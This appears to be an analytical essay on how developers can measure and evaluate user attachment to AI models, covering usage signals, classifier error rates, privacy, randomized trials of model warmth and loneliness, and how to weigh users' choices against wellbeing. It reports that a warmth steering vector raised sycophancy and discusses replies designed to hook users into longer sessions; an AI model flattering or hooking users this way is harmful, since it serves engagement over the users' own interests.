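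Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that users asked for personal guidance in about 6% of roughly 639,000 conversations from March and April 2026, with one conversation per user. This figure isn't directly comparable to the earlier 2.9%, because guidance includes questions about careers, health and money. Relationships made up 12% of the guidance conversations, or about 0.7% of the sample.

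Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) measured attachment more directly in *Who's in Charge?*. They had Claude rate 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week of December 2025 on a four-level scale. Mild attachment means a comfortable bond with pleasant routines. Moderate attachment includes statements such as "you understand me better than anyone", and severe attachment means the user's identity has become tied to the AI. In Anthropic's summary, mild attachment appears in about one conversation in 150 and severe attachment in one in 1,200. Severe reliance, where the user can't get through the day without the AI, appears in one in 2,500.

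These ratings are weak evidence of attachment to a particular model. Sharma and colleagues found that most of the moderately or severely attached users were attached to the AI itself, and fewer to a character they had constructed, but the researchers didn't ask whether users would accept the next version of Claude. Some of the most attached users kept "memory files" recording a partner's name, anniversaries and shared history to preserve the same identity between conversations. These users might move their companion to a new model without much grief, or might find that the new model reproduces it poorly.

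### Stated purpose, description and transcript

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared what people say with what they do on Character.AI, a service where users talk to characters that they or others have created. Their study, *The Rise of AI Companions*, is unrelated to the Elon University survey of the same title. They surveyed 1,131 US adults who used the service, 237 of whom donated their chats, a total of 4,664 sessions.

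When participants had to choose one main reason for using chatbots, 11.8% chose companionship. But 51.0% used words such as "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner" to describe their relationship with the chatbot they used most. Of those who chose a different main reason, 46.8% used such words, and they made up about four in ten of the whole sample.

Both answers can be true despite the apparently large gap between stated purpose and actual use, because someone can come mainly for entertainment and also grow fond of a character. Descriptions can also mislead, since "my boyfriend" on a roleplay service may be a role in a story.

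The donated chats have the same problem. Zhang and colleagues counted 92.9% of donors as having at least one companionship-like conversation and 68.0% of sessions as containing romantic or intimate roleplay. They acknowledge that some of this is storytelling, not part of a continuing relationship. The donors also volunteered, and people with embarrassing chats may have declined.

One of the figures for the chats can't be right as worded. Zhang and colleagues report that 47.8% of donors who had not named companionship as their main use had at least one companionship-like conversation. For that to be consistent with the 92.9% figure for all donors, about 86% of donors would have to have named companionship as their main use, compared with 11.8% of the full sample. The 47.8% figure is more doubtful, since about 80% of the donors who came mainly for entertainment had conversations involving emotional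 support.

People on general-purpose services also mix purposes. In interviews for *Digital Companionship* (2025), 13 of 15 ChatGPT users treated it mainly as a productivity tool, yet participants moved between tasks and emotional conversation. A developer that labels each user's purpose as "tool" or "companion" will therefore misdescribe many of them, and would do better to label conversations.

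### Signals of attachment and their innocent explanations

Developers can look for six signals of attachment in their logs, but each also has duller explanations.

Phang and colleagues found that total time predicted emotional engagement better than anything else they examined. But most of their power users rarely had an emotional conversation, so time is a poor way to identify emotionally engaged individuals. A long session may also just reflect a hard task. The developer can separate time by purpose and check how it changes when a faster model is released. Users who only wanted a task done should spend less time, while those who wanted company have little reason to.

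**Return visits.** Many people come back to an AI model because they need it for work. In its June Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) found that Claude use follows the working week and that personal requests rise at weekends. If a user's visits stop whenever she is on holiday, they are probably for work. Weekend visits don't prove attachment either, since people also ask for recipes then. Habit is harder to rule out, but one check is to switch off reminder notifications for a random group of users. Visits that depend on reminders should fall, whereas someone who misses the model will open the app anyway.

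**Emotional disclosure.** Joan may tell a model about her marriage because it is free, private and available at midnight, in which case any model would do. In a trial by Kirk and colleagues, people felt fairly comfortable disclosing personal information in every condition, including with models deliberately made cold. Joan's behavior after switching models is better evidence of attachment. If she confides in the new model as readily as the old one from the first week, she is comfortable with AI in general. If she becomes guarded, or returns to the old model only for those conversations, her attachment is more specific to the old model.

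Choosing an old model over the default is a stronger signal than the others so far because the user has to act. But some menus remember a choice, so one click in March can look like 200 choices by autumn. The developer can reset the menu and count who picks the old model again. Users may also have a practical reason, such as prompts they have tuned to the old model or a task it does better. It helps to check what they use it for. Someone who uses the old model only for spreadsheets is choosing it because it works well for that task, and the developer can test this by offering to help convert their prompts.

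Continuing to pay for a subscription that includes an old model doesn't necessarily show attachment to it, since an employer may be covering the subscription or the user may have forgotten to cancel. The developer can first check whether subscribers use the old model at all. It can then sell access to that model separately, at prices that vary randomly between users, with the new model available at no extra charge. Even then, a buyer may be paying to keep years of stored conversations, which is the case if she loses interest in the old model once she can move them elsewhere.

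**Distress after an outage.** Complaints during a full outage don't show whether users are attached to a model or rely on it, since a student with an essay due at midnight will be frantic when ChatGPT goes down, whatever she feels about it. An outage of one model is more informative because users can switch to another. Most of those who needed the work done will switch and calm down, while those who still ask for the missing model an hour later are refusing a substitute. Sharma and colleagues' rating scale makes it difficult to distinguish attachment from reliance, because it treats distress when the AI is unavailable as a sign of reliance.

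Complaints about changes to a model are also hard to interpret. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026), an analysis of Reddit posts, found that posts about companionship were more than twice as likely as posts about therapy to mention a recent decline in quality. Companionship users may be more sensitive to a change in personality, or an update may have made the model worse at the kind of conversation they wanted. The developer can give the old and new versions the same set of earlier prompts and have people who have used neither version compare the answers. If they also find the new version worse, the complaints are at least partly about quality.

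Most of these checks require an experiment or a planned change, so a developer that only collects logs will have very little data about refusal, even if it has plenty about use.

### OpenAI's estimate of heightened attachment

OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025) that 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, show "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment". Sharma and colleagues put ChatGPT's weekly users at over 800 million, so 0.15% is about 1.2 million people.

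OpenAI started with a written guide that separates healthy engagement from worrying patterns, such as an exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations. Outside mental health experts reviewed the guide's definitions. The company then used a detection system to estimate how often such patterns occur in real traffic. It called this an initial analysis and warned that later measurements might not be comparable, because its definitions and methods would change.

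The high threshold helps explain why 0.15% is so far below the 4% of UK adults who told Kirk and colleagues that they seek companionship or support from AI every day. Someone can talk to ChatGPT every evening and still see her friends. The estimate is closer to a count of possible harm than of attachment, so a developer that used it to estimate how many people would miss a model would leave out everyone whose bond is strong but harmless.

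Together, the two percentages imply that if flagged users send as many messages as the average user, about one in five of their messages shows signs of attachment. If they send five times as many, about one in 25 does. In that second case, even the people OpenAI is most worried about use ChatGPT mostly for other things.

### Classifier error when few users are attached

OpenAI compares its task to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose a service has 1,000,000 weekly users, of whom 1,000 are attached. Its classifier catches 80% of the attached users and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest:

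- correct flags: 1,000 × 0.80 = 800
- false flags: 999,000 × 0.001 = 999

The classifier flags 1,799 users, or 0.18%, when only 0.10% are attached. More than half of the flagged users aren't attached, even though the classifier is right about 99.9% of unattached users.

The calculation also works in reverse. If f is the share of users the classifier flags, s the share of attached users it catches and e the share of unattached users it wrongly flags, the true share is

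p = (f − e) ÷ (s − e).

OpenAI did not publish what share of real cases its system catches or what share of non-cases it wrongly flags. Suppose that its 0.15% estimate is the share of users flagged, and that the system catches 80% of real cases. The true share would then be 0.19% if the system made no false flags, 0.06% if it wrongly flagged 0.1% of non-cases, and zero if it wrongly flagged 0.15% of them. A false-flag rate too small to notice in ordinary testing could therefore account for the whole estimate.

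Measuring such a small error rate requires checking many conversations. Anthropic had three people label 100 conversations that users had agreed to share, and their labels for the type of emotional conversation matched Claude's 84.3% of the time. If a classifier makes no false flags in 100 unemotional conversations, its true rate of false flags could still be as high as 3%. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the developer would need about 3,000 such conversations without a mistake. Even Anthropic's 2.9% figure would be about two-thirds false flags if Claude wrongly flagged 2% of ordinary conversations.

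Sharma and colleagues report that more than 95% of Claude's ratings fell within one level of a human's. On their four-level scale, this measure counts a rating of "mild" as agreement even when the human saw no attachment. This problem affects their figures for mild cases more than those for severe ones. They describe their results as a broad picture rather than precise estimates.

Counting users adds another error: heavy users look more attached simply because they have more conversations that could be wrongly flagged. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of conversations and the developer counts anyone with at least one flag, a person with two conversations a week has a 0.2% chance of a false flag that week, and a person with 20 has about a 2% chance. Phang and colleagues avoided this error by using the share of each person's conversations that triggered a classifier. A developer could also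 require flags on several different days before counting someone.

### The privacy cost of looking

The direct remedy for classifier error is for people to read a sample of flagged and unflagged conversations, which is what users would least like. Phang and colleagues had no one read the conversations. Their classifiers returned only labels, and the study stored no conversation content. But to follow people over time, they had to link those labels to internal user identifiers. A record that 40% of a user's conversations show loneliness, and that the share rises each month, is sensitive even if it contains none of the user's words. A company could use such records to protect users, or to work out who would pay the most to keep a companion.

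To protect users' privacy, Anthropic's analysis tool groups conversations and summarises the groups, so the company learns less about individuals. Neither its 2025 study of emotional use nor Sharma and colleagues' study followed anyone from one conversation to the next. One person's nightly visits would appear as unrelated conversations, if they appeared at all. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes emotional dependency hard to study.

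Consent avoids the problem only for users who give it, and only about a fifth of Zhang and colleagues' participants donated chats. Developers can also give outside researchers access. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes a pilot with groups at Stanford and Oxford and with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Such arrangements reduce reliance on developers to assess their own products, but users have to trust more people.

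Without reading any conversations, a developer can see which model people chose, whether they chose it again after a reset, and whether they switched during an outage. Joan's developer could begin with those records, total them across users, and delete the individual histories after a fixed period. It could then ask for permission to study the conversations of a random sample of people who kept choosing the old model and a sample of those who didn't. Comparing how often each group refused would give the developer some idea of whom it was missing.

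## Testing whether attachment goes with benefit

Joan's developer may conclude from usage records that she is attached to the old model, but can't tell from them whether it is good for her. People go back to things that help them, such as a close friendship, and to things that don't, such as a slot machine. To find out whether the old model helps Joan, the developer has to measure what she gets from the conversations as well as how strongly she seeks them.

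### Liking and wanting

Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it again. The two usually go together, but research on addiction has found that they can diverge. For example, a gambler may feel a stronger urge to play a slot machine while enjoying it less.

A single survey can't detect enjoyment falling while attachment grows. Suppose that in her first week Joan rates her enjoyment of the model at 80 out of 100 and how much she would miss it at 30. Two months later, her ratings are 65 and 60. Either survey alone would show someone who likes the model, but comparing them shows that she enjoys it less and would miss it more. Comparing Joan's ratings with her own earlier ones also removes differences in how people use the scale.

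A test has to measure wellbeing as well as enjoyment and attachment, because falling enjoyment and growing attachment don't prove harm. Kirk and colleagues point out that excitement also fades in long human relationships, while attachment deepens and the partners benefit.

### Setting a model's warmth with a steering vector

Kirk and colleagues wanted to know whether a relationship-seeking model makes liking and wanting diverge. Such a model jokes, simulates emotion, claims to have had personal experiences, reveals more about itself over time and acts as if it is invested in the user. To test this, they needed versions of one model that differed in little besides this behaviour.

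They used Llama-3.1-70B, a Meta model whose internal workings outsiders can modify. Each layer of a language model turns the text into long lists of numbers, called activations, which the next layer works from. A steering vector is a list of the same length that researchers add to the activations at one layer to push the answers in a chosen direction. To find theirs, Kirk and colleagues used about 16,000 pairs of replies, one relationship-seeking and one relationship-avoiding. They adjusted the vector until adding it made the first kind of reply more likely and subtracting it made the second kind more likely. They could then set the dose with a multiplier, λ:

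steered activations = original activations + λ × steering vector

The trials used five values of λ. At 0 the model behaves as usual, at 0.5 and 1 it is warmer, and at −0.5 and −1 it is colder.

Written instructions can also make a model warm or cold, but users can change that manner by asking. When simulated users asked for a different manner partway through a conversation, instructed models moved about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while steered models moved less than a quarter of a point. A check with 297 people confirmed that perceived warmth rose steadily with λ and that the answers stayed coherent.

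The vector also increased sycophancy on standard tests, from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5. The trials used a narrower range of λ, but people given warm versions may still have been responding partly to being agreed with.

### Results after a month

The main trial began with 2,028 UK adults, chosen to match the census on age, gender and race. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned each person a value of λ, a subject (personal and emotional matters or UK policy) and a model with or without memory of earlier conversations. Participants talked to their assigned model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They rated it after each conversation and answered questions about attachment on Fridays. In a separate study, 1,506 people had one conversation and answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

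In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had narrowed to 4 points. Roughly half of that narrowing came from people tiring of the warm versions, whose ratings fell by 0.17 points a session, or only about three points over the month. The rest came from people growing to like the cold versions, whose ratings rose by 0.19 points a session. Ratings of helpfulness barely differed (+0.22 points, 95% confidence interval −1.85 to 2.29).

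Separation distress was 6.04 points higher with the warm versions. It rose over the month in every condition, slightly faster with the warmer ones. People rated the warm versions about 10 points higher on how well they felt understood, but that feeling faded over time. At the end, people who had talked to a warm version scored 5.83 points higher on their inclination to seek AI companionship in future. They also placed their model about 14 points closer to "friend" on a scale from tool to friend. Whether users call a model a tool therefore depends partly on the model they are given.

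Engagement and attachment peaked at a warmth setting of λ = 0.5 and were lower at λ = 1. By the team's measure, the median model released in 2025 behaved like Llama at λ = 0.28, slightly closer to that peak than to the neutral setting.

Before and after the month, participants completed standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and general wellbeing. Kirk and colleagues combined the answers into two scores. Warm and cold versions differed by 0.00 standard deviations on emotional health (interval −0.05 to 0.05) and by 0.04 on social health (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals are consistent with only small average effects. Immediately after a conversation, warm versions improved people's mood by 2.5 points more than cold versions, but this advantage also shrank.

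These results show that warmth added no discernible benefit. They don't show that the conversations had no benefit, because everyone in the main trial talked to an AI model. The closest comparison with not using AI is the single-conversation study, but Kirk and colleagues did not randomly assign people between the two studies. Compared with people in that study, those who discussed emotional matters for a month were no better off, while those who discussed policy had slightly better emotional health, by 0.09 standard deviations. The interval printed for this figure, 0.08 to 0.25, isn't centred on 0.09, so one of the numbers is probably wrong.

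### Whether attachment outlasted enjoyment

Kirk and colleagues conclude that wanting persisted while liking declined. They measured separation distress by agreement with one statement, "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week." Some people may have agreed out of politeness, which would make the overall level of distress unreliable. The comparison between versions is more reliable, because random assignment should make polite people equally common in each group. Politeness would bias this comparison only if warm models themselves made people more polite in surveys.

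The timing of the increase is a larger problem. Distress rose mainly in the last week, when the statement was about conversations ending for good and not just until Monday, as on earlier Fridays. The results therefore don't show that wanting grew steadily. People may have become attached early and noticed only when they faced a real loss, or they may have been sad that a paid routine was ending. But everyone's payments ended, so that can't explain why people with warm versions were sadder.

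The researchers also tested attachment through behaviour. At the end, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the model or leave at once. Pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took extra time for no extra money. Some 44% said goodbye, and their average separation distress was 65.6, against 35.9 for those who left. The statement about sadness therefore did predict whether individuals would say goodbye. However, the rate of goodbyes did not differ significantly on average between warm and cold versions. Goodbyes were most common at moderate warmth but also fairly common with the coldest version, and 15.8% of people felt worse after saying goodbye to that version. This behavioural test therefore doesn't confirm the simple claim that warmth increases attachment.

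The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high after a month as after a single conversation (roughly 44% versus 28%). This fits the idea that attachment grows with exposure, but the two groups came from separate studies, and people who have just completed twenty sessions may also feel that a goodbye is the proper way to finish.

Participants did not choose their model, so differences between versions can be attributed to the models rather than to differences in who picked them. But the average includes people who would have stopped using a warm chatbot after one evening. People who would choose such a model might enjoy it for longer and become more attached to it. The trial also never offered participants a substitute that they could refuse, so it measured sadness at an ending rather than a preference for one model over another.

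Kirk and colleagues found that wanting rose while liking fell in 23% of participants. Both rose in 45%, which was the most common pattern. They estimate that for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person shows rising wanting and falling liking. This classification ignores the size of the changes, so it could include someone whose liking fell by a single point.

Good evidence still supports the finding that warmth made people sadder to stop, even though its extra appeal shrank and it did not measurably improve their wellbeing. The evidence that attachment kept growing after enjoyment had gone is much weaker, because most of the enjoyment remained at the end.

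### Heavy use and dependence

The joint project in which OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab searched ChatGPT conversations also included a trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined a mode (text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice) with a type of topic (personal, impersonal or freely chosen). They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning compulsive use that damages the rest of a person's life.

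People who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, even after adjusting for their starting scores. This is a correlation, because the researchers assigned the voice and the topic but let participants decide how long to talk, and daily averages ranged from one minute to nearly 28. The adjustment accounts for people who were already lonely, but not for someone whose partner leaves in the second week and who then talks more and feels worse. To show that long use causes dependence, researchers would have to assign the number of minutes at random.

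In the first version of the paper, from March 2025, Fang and colleagues reported that the voice groups did slightly better than the text group at equal amounts of use. Adjusting for use undoes some of the benefit of random assignment. The engaging voice led people to talk for longer, 6.2 minutes a day against 4.4 for text, so a person who talked for six minutes was fairly typical in the engaging voice group but unusually keen in the text group. In the October 2025 revision, they report no significant effects of the assigned conditions. Loneliness fell slightly across all the groups over the month, but the study had no group that stayed away from chatbots, so the season could have been the cause.

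### Evidence that companions help

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known evidence of benefit. In one experiment, online workers spent 15 minutes with a chatbot companion, with another person, on YouTube or doing nothing. Another group talked to a chatbot they believed was human. Participants rated their loneliness before and after on a 100-point scale. It fell from 33.5 to 26.8 with the chatbot and from 38.4 to 31.3 with a person, so the two helped about equally. The 3-point fall with YouTube was not statistically significant, and loneliness rose by 5 points among people who did nothing.

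The researchers excluded 305 of the 601 people they recruited for failing comprehension checks, but say the results hold when they drop the confusing question that caused the failures. The comparison with doing nothing favors the chatbot, since participants in that group had to sit without any device, pet or company. People also expected the chatbot to leave them lonelier than it did, so someone who says that a companion wouldn't help may be wrong.

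In another experiment, De Freitas and colleagues had people talk to an AI companion every day for a week. Loneliness fell, but it also fell in the control group. Their other experiments suggest that companions reduce loneliness mainly by making people feel heard.

An app designed for wellbeing has produced longer-lasting gains. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), researchers randomly assigned some students to use the app, called Flourish, for six weeks. These students reported more positive emotion than the control group by week four, and the difference reached 0.33 standard deviations by week six. They opened the app on about 3.5 days a week, although the study required only two. The analysis included everyone given the app, however little they used it, so the result isn't limited to frequent users. But the control group didn't receive the app, so the users' expectation of feeling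 better may account for some of the gain.

Trials of ordinary chatbots lasting several weeks have been less encouraging. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025), 183 people either used a companion chatbot or played word games for three weeks, and the study found no overall effect on social health. In *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* (Li, Folk and colleagues, 2026), 296 first-semester students spent two weeks texting a supportive chatbot, texting another new student or keeping a short journal. Only those who texted a student became less lonely, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, notes that the paired students had briefly met in person beforehand, which may have given them an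 advantage.

After that trial, students in the chatbot group were more likely to continue than those who had kept a journal, though less likely than those who had texted a person. The chatbot had not reduced their loneliness, so a developer that used return visits to measure its benefit would have overestimated how much it helped with loneliness.

### Trials in which people chose their AI

Two trials from 2026 gave participants more choice. In one, reported in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik asked French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with any AI tool they liked for 28 days, while a control group carried on as usual. The trial had 12,365 participants in all, according to Osmonbekov's *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (2026). The people assigned to talk to AI rated the conversations as enjoyable, but became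 lonelier and less satisfied with life than the control group. They also ate more meals alone and spent less time with friends and family.

This is good evidence that enjoyable conversations can go with worse outcomes. However, participants chose the tool but not the activity, and many may not have wanted to discuss their lives with an AI. Fréget told Osmonbekov that some conversations may have prolonged rumination, but a daily instruction to talk about oneself could do that with or without AI. A control group that kept a diary would help separate the effect of the AI from the effect of the instruction.

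Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, studied 625 people who already used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They blocked more than thirty AI assistants for two weeks for some participants and one day for the rest. The two-week group became less lonely by 0.10 standard deviations and saw more people in person. Two weeks after the break, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. The break had no significant effect on emotional state or general wellbeing.

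These users had chosen ChatGPT, but 84.4% used it most often for productivity. Some said that during the break they asked friends or colleagues questions they would normally have asked an AI. A model can therefore affect loneliness without any emotional bond. Zhao and colleagues also accepted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week. Joan might have refused, in which case the trial provides little evidence about users like her.

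Studies of people who chose an AI companion have mostly been observational. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained AI companionship to less interaction with other people and, through that, to lower wellbeing. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a 12-month study in four countries in which loneliness and chatbot companionship each appeared to increase the other. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes a study that compared nearly 2,000 Replika users' Reddit posts in the years before and after they first mentioned the app, and found more signs of loneliness and depression in the later posts. People may turn to a companion just as their lives are getting worse, and statistical adjustment can only partly correct for that.

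### Why the results disagree

| Trial | People | Duration | Comparison | Loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | Online workers | 15 minutes | Doing nothing, YouTube or a person | Fell with the chatbot |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 people | 3 weeks | Word games | No overall effect |
| Li and colleagues | 296 new students | 2 weeks | Journal or another student | Fell only with another student |
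| Fréget and colleagues | 12,365 French adults | 28 days | Usual life | Rose with AI conversations |
| Zhao and colleagues | 625 ChatGPT users | 2-week break | 1-day break | Fell during the break |

Much of the disagreement probably comes from when researchers asked about loneliness. De Freitas and colleagues asked immediately after a conversation, while the longer trials asked about life in general. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, warm models improved people's mood after conversations but didn't change their wellbeing over the month. The same person could feel better every night and be no less lonely by the end of the month, or lonelier if the conversations replace calls to her sister.

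Her alternatives matter for the same reason. A companion may help if she would otherwise sit alone, since the relevant comparison is then with doing nothing, but the French trial is closer to her situation if she would otherwise see friends. Older adults who live alone might therefore benefit more than students, but there is little evidence for this. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* pooled three trials totaling 190 participants, and the interval around the result includes both a large benefit and a large harm.

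The type of product may explain some of the remaining difference. Flourish's designers wanted to improve wellbeing, whereas participants in the French trial mostly got the default conversational style of the tool they chose. Flourish's trial also measured positive emotion, which can improve without any change in loneliness.

None of these trials took people who already had a companion and randomly assigned them to keep it or lose it. Joan's developer needs that comparison and could run such a trial itself.

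### A test a developer could run

The developer should recruit users who keep choosing the old model after it resets the menu, along with a random sample of other users. Before assigning anyone, it should ask which model they would pick for the next eight weeks and how much they would need to be paid to go without it for two weeks. It should then randomly give half of them the old model and half the new one. Among people who asked for the old model, the difference between those who got it and those who didn't shows what the model does for users who want it, which the average across everyone can't show. A third group could choose freely, so that the developer can see whether being assigned a model changes how people respond to it.

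Participants would rate their enjoyment after randomly selected conversations throughout the study. Once a week they would also answer a question about wanting, such as "How much would you mind going without this model for the next two weeks?" The question always refers to the same length of absence, which avoids the change in meaning that affected the last week of Kirk and colleagues' trial.

The planned break would last two weeks. Half the participants, chosen at random, would take it in weeks three and four, and the rest in weeks seven and eight. During weeks three and four, the developer could compare people on a break with similar people who still have their model. Half of those on a break should be free to use the developer's other models, and half should agree to use no AI at all. As in an outage of a single model, people who miss their usual model even when they have a substitute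 are probably attached to it. When the break ends, the developer should turn off reminders and record who comes back.

Wellbeing measures should include loneliness, depression, general wellbeing and hours spent with other people. Participants would complete them at the start, just before and after the break, at the end and a month later, but never straight after a conversation. The developer could also borrow the weekly question in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) about whether people preferred AI or humans for personal advice.

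The likely effects are small, so the test needs many participants. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, each group needs about 16 ÷ d² people. Detecting an effect of 0.10, the size that Zhao and colleagues found, requires about 1,600 people per group. If starting and final scores correlate at 0.7, adjusting for starting scores reduces this to about 1,600 × (1 − 0.7²), or 816. Comparisons within smaller groups, such as people who live alone, would require a larger total sample.

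Distress in the first days of the break shows that people want the model, not that it benefits them. If people like Joan are upset at first but by the second week are less lonely and see more of their friends, their attachment is a poor guide to what helps them. If they are lonelier throughout and recover when the model returns, it was probably helping them.

Losing a companion could be dangerous for someone in crisis, so the developer should screen for that risk, offer human support and restore the model immediately to anyone who asks. It should keep surveying people who end the break early and analyse them in their original group. They are probably among the most attached, so dropping them would exclude many of the users the developer most needs to understand.

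## Choosing a standard when words and behaviour disagree

Suppose Joan writes in a survey that her bond with an old model is bad for her, because she goes to bed too late and has stopped calling her sister. She still opens the model every night. The developer could go by what she does, what she would want on reflection, what makes her life go better, or a procedure she has accepted for settling such conflicts. The developer could learn from a planned break how her sleep and loneliness change without the model, but it would still have to decide whether her wellbeing should outweigh her requests or her habits.

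### Four standards applied to Joan

A developer that follows Joan's choices would leave her access and the model's manner as they are. She knows her evenings better than a company does, and she lives with the consequences. The company may want her subscription, or may want to stop paying to run an old model, so it isn't a neutral judge of her interests. Beshears and colleagues doubt that choices always match interests, but they would still choose consumer autonomy over government paternalism if they had to pick one. But if Joan deletes the app on Sunday and reinstalls it on Monday, her choices conflict, and the developer has to decide which to follow.

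A considered preference is what a person would endorse after reflection, with relevant information and experience. It is still Joan's own preference, and it allows for the lapses that most people recognise in themselves. If she still thinks the bond is bad after some evenings without the model, a developer using this standard would help her cut down. The developer wouldn't act on a single survey answer, which she may have written after a bad night.

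The case for following wellbeing is that satisfying people's preferences matters largely because it tends to make their lives go better. If the break left Joan lonelier and no better rested, a developer using this standard would have a reason to keep the model available despite her complaint. If the break helped, the developer would have a reason to limit her use even if she asked for more. But an average from a trial is weak evidence about one person, and Joan may care about other things, such as finishing a novel she is writing with the model.

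People who disagree about which standard to use can still agree on a fair procedure for settling conflicts, which is especially useful when the company has a stake in the outcome. For example, Joan could set a midnight limit during the day, with a 24-hour delay before she can loosen it. The developer would enforce the limit because she had accepted the rule. To count as accepting it, she would have to understand the rule, be able to refuse it without losing the service, and have a way to contest it. Ticking a box under the terms of service wouldn't be enough. Even with this procedure, a user who is harming herself might never set a limit.

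### How use can rise while its value falls

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show that a company can harm users by following their behaviour even if it only wants to please them. They wrote about social media feeds, but their mathematics also fits a conversation if each reply counts as an item in the feed. They divide the user into an impulsive "system 1" and a forward-looking "system 2", and treat system 2's preferences as the person's actual ones. Four quantities describe a visit:

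- v̄ is the average value to system 2 of each reply while it still wants more
- W is the value of what Joan would otherwise do in that time, such as sleep
- q is the probability, after each reply, that system 2 still wants another
- p is the probability that a reply hooks system 1, so that Joan continues without considering whether to stop

System 2 wants 1/(1 − q) replies on average and gains v̄ − W from each. Once it has had enough, Joan can leave only when a reply fails to hook system 1. On average she reads another p/(1 − p) replies, each of which costs her W and gives her nothing. The expected length of a visit, T, and its net value to system 2, S, are therefore

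T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

If S would be negative, system 2 doesn't open the app at all.

Suppose W = 1 and q = 0.8, so Joan wants five replies. The table compares two cases. In the first, each reply is worth 2 however strongly the replies hook her. In the second, whatever hooks her also makes the replies better, so v̄ = 2 + 0.8p.

| p | Replies read | Net value if replies stay equally good | Net value if hooks improve replies |
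|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 | 4.2 |
| 0.9 | 0 | Joan stays away | Joan stays away |

If the replies stay equally good, Joan's use rises from five replies to nine while the value of her visit falls from 5 to 1. A developer that looked only at session length would think the product was steadily improving until p passed about 0.83, when she would quit "cold turkey". If the hooks also improve the replies, the value of a visit peaks at p = 0.5. A warmer manner might work like this, making conversations both more worthwhile and harder to leave. Joan would then lose something if the developer removed all of it.

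Because the session lengths are the same in both cases, the developer needs other data to tell them apart. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking people how long they meant to stay. At p = 0.8, Joan would say she meant to stay for five replies, but the log would show nine. The developer could also suggest breaks and see whether people leave at once, or compare satisfaction with session length. If satisfaction rises with length and then falls, the conversations are probably valuable but hard to stop.

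The theory explains why Joan stays too long better than why she comes back. In the theory, System 2 decides whether to open the app, so if she returns every night, she must expect the visits to be worth it overall. A notification might draw her in before she has weighed whether to visit. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that posts embedded on other sites do this. Habit could also bring her back, but they assume that users don't change and leave habit formation to future work.

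They also hold the user's alternatives fixed, which could mislead a developer about attachment. Suppose Joan's sister stops expecting her calls, and the value of Joan's other options, W, falls from 1 to 0.5. At p = 0.8, with equally good replies, the net value of her visit rises from 1 to 5.5, so the model looks better only because her life outside it has got worse.

### When choices are poor evidence

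Beshears and colleagues say five factors can separate people's choices from their interests, and these apply to attachment in different ways. One is passive choice, for which their evidence comes from retirement savings. Six months after being hired, 25% to 43% of employees at four companies had joined the plan when they had to opt in, compared with 86% to 96% when enrolment was automatic. Similarly, a user's attachment to a default model is real, but it doesn't show that she would have chosen that model over the others on offer.

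Complexity also favours the familiar model, because people tend to put off hard decisions and avoid complicated options. If a menu lists six models with similar names and Joan keeps using the one she knows, that is weak evidence that she prefers it until the developer makes the models easy to compare.

Beshears and colleagues would deal with limited experience by giving more weight to the choices of experienced people. New credit card holders pay four times as much in fees as experienced ones, mostly because they haven't yet learned how to avoid them. This remedy works badly for attachment, because experience with a model also changes what Joan wants, while cardholders want to avoid fees both before and after they learn how.

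On marketing, they discuss people who buy Coke despite preferring Pepsi in blind tests. If the Coke bottle adds to the pleasure, there may be nothing wrong with the preference. They are more critical of marketing that persuades investors to pay high fees for an index fund when cheaper funds offer the same thing. A model's name and personality may add to Joan's enjoyment, as the Coke bottle does. But if the name and personality lead her to believe something false, such as that the model thinks about her between conversations, they are more like the sales pitch for the fund.

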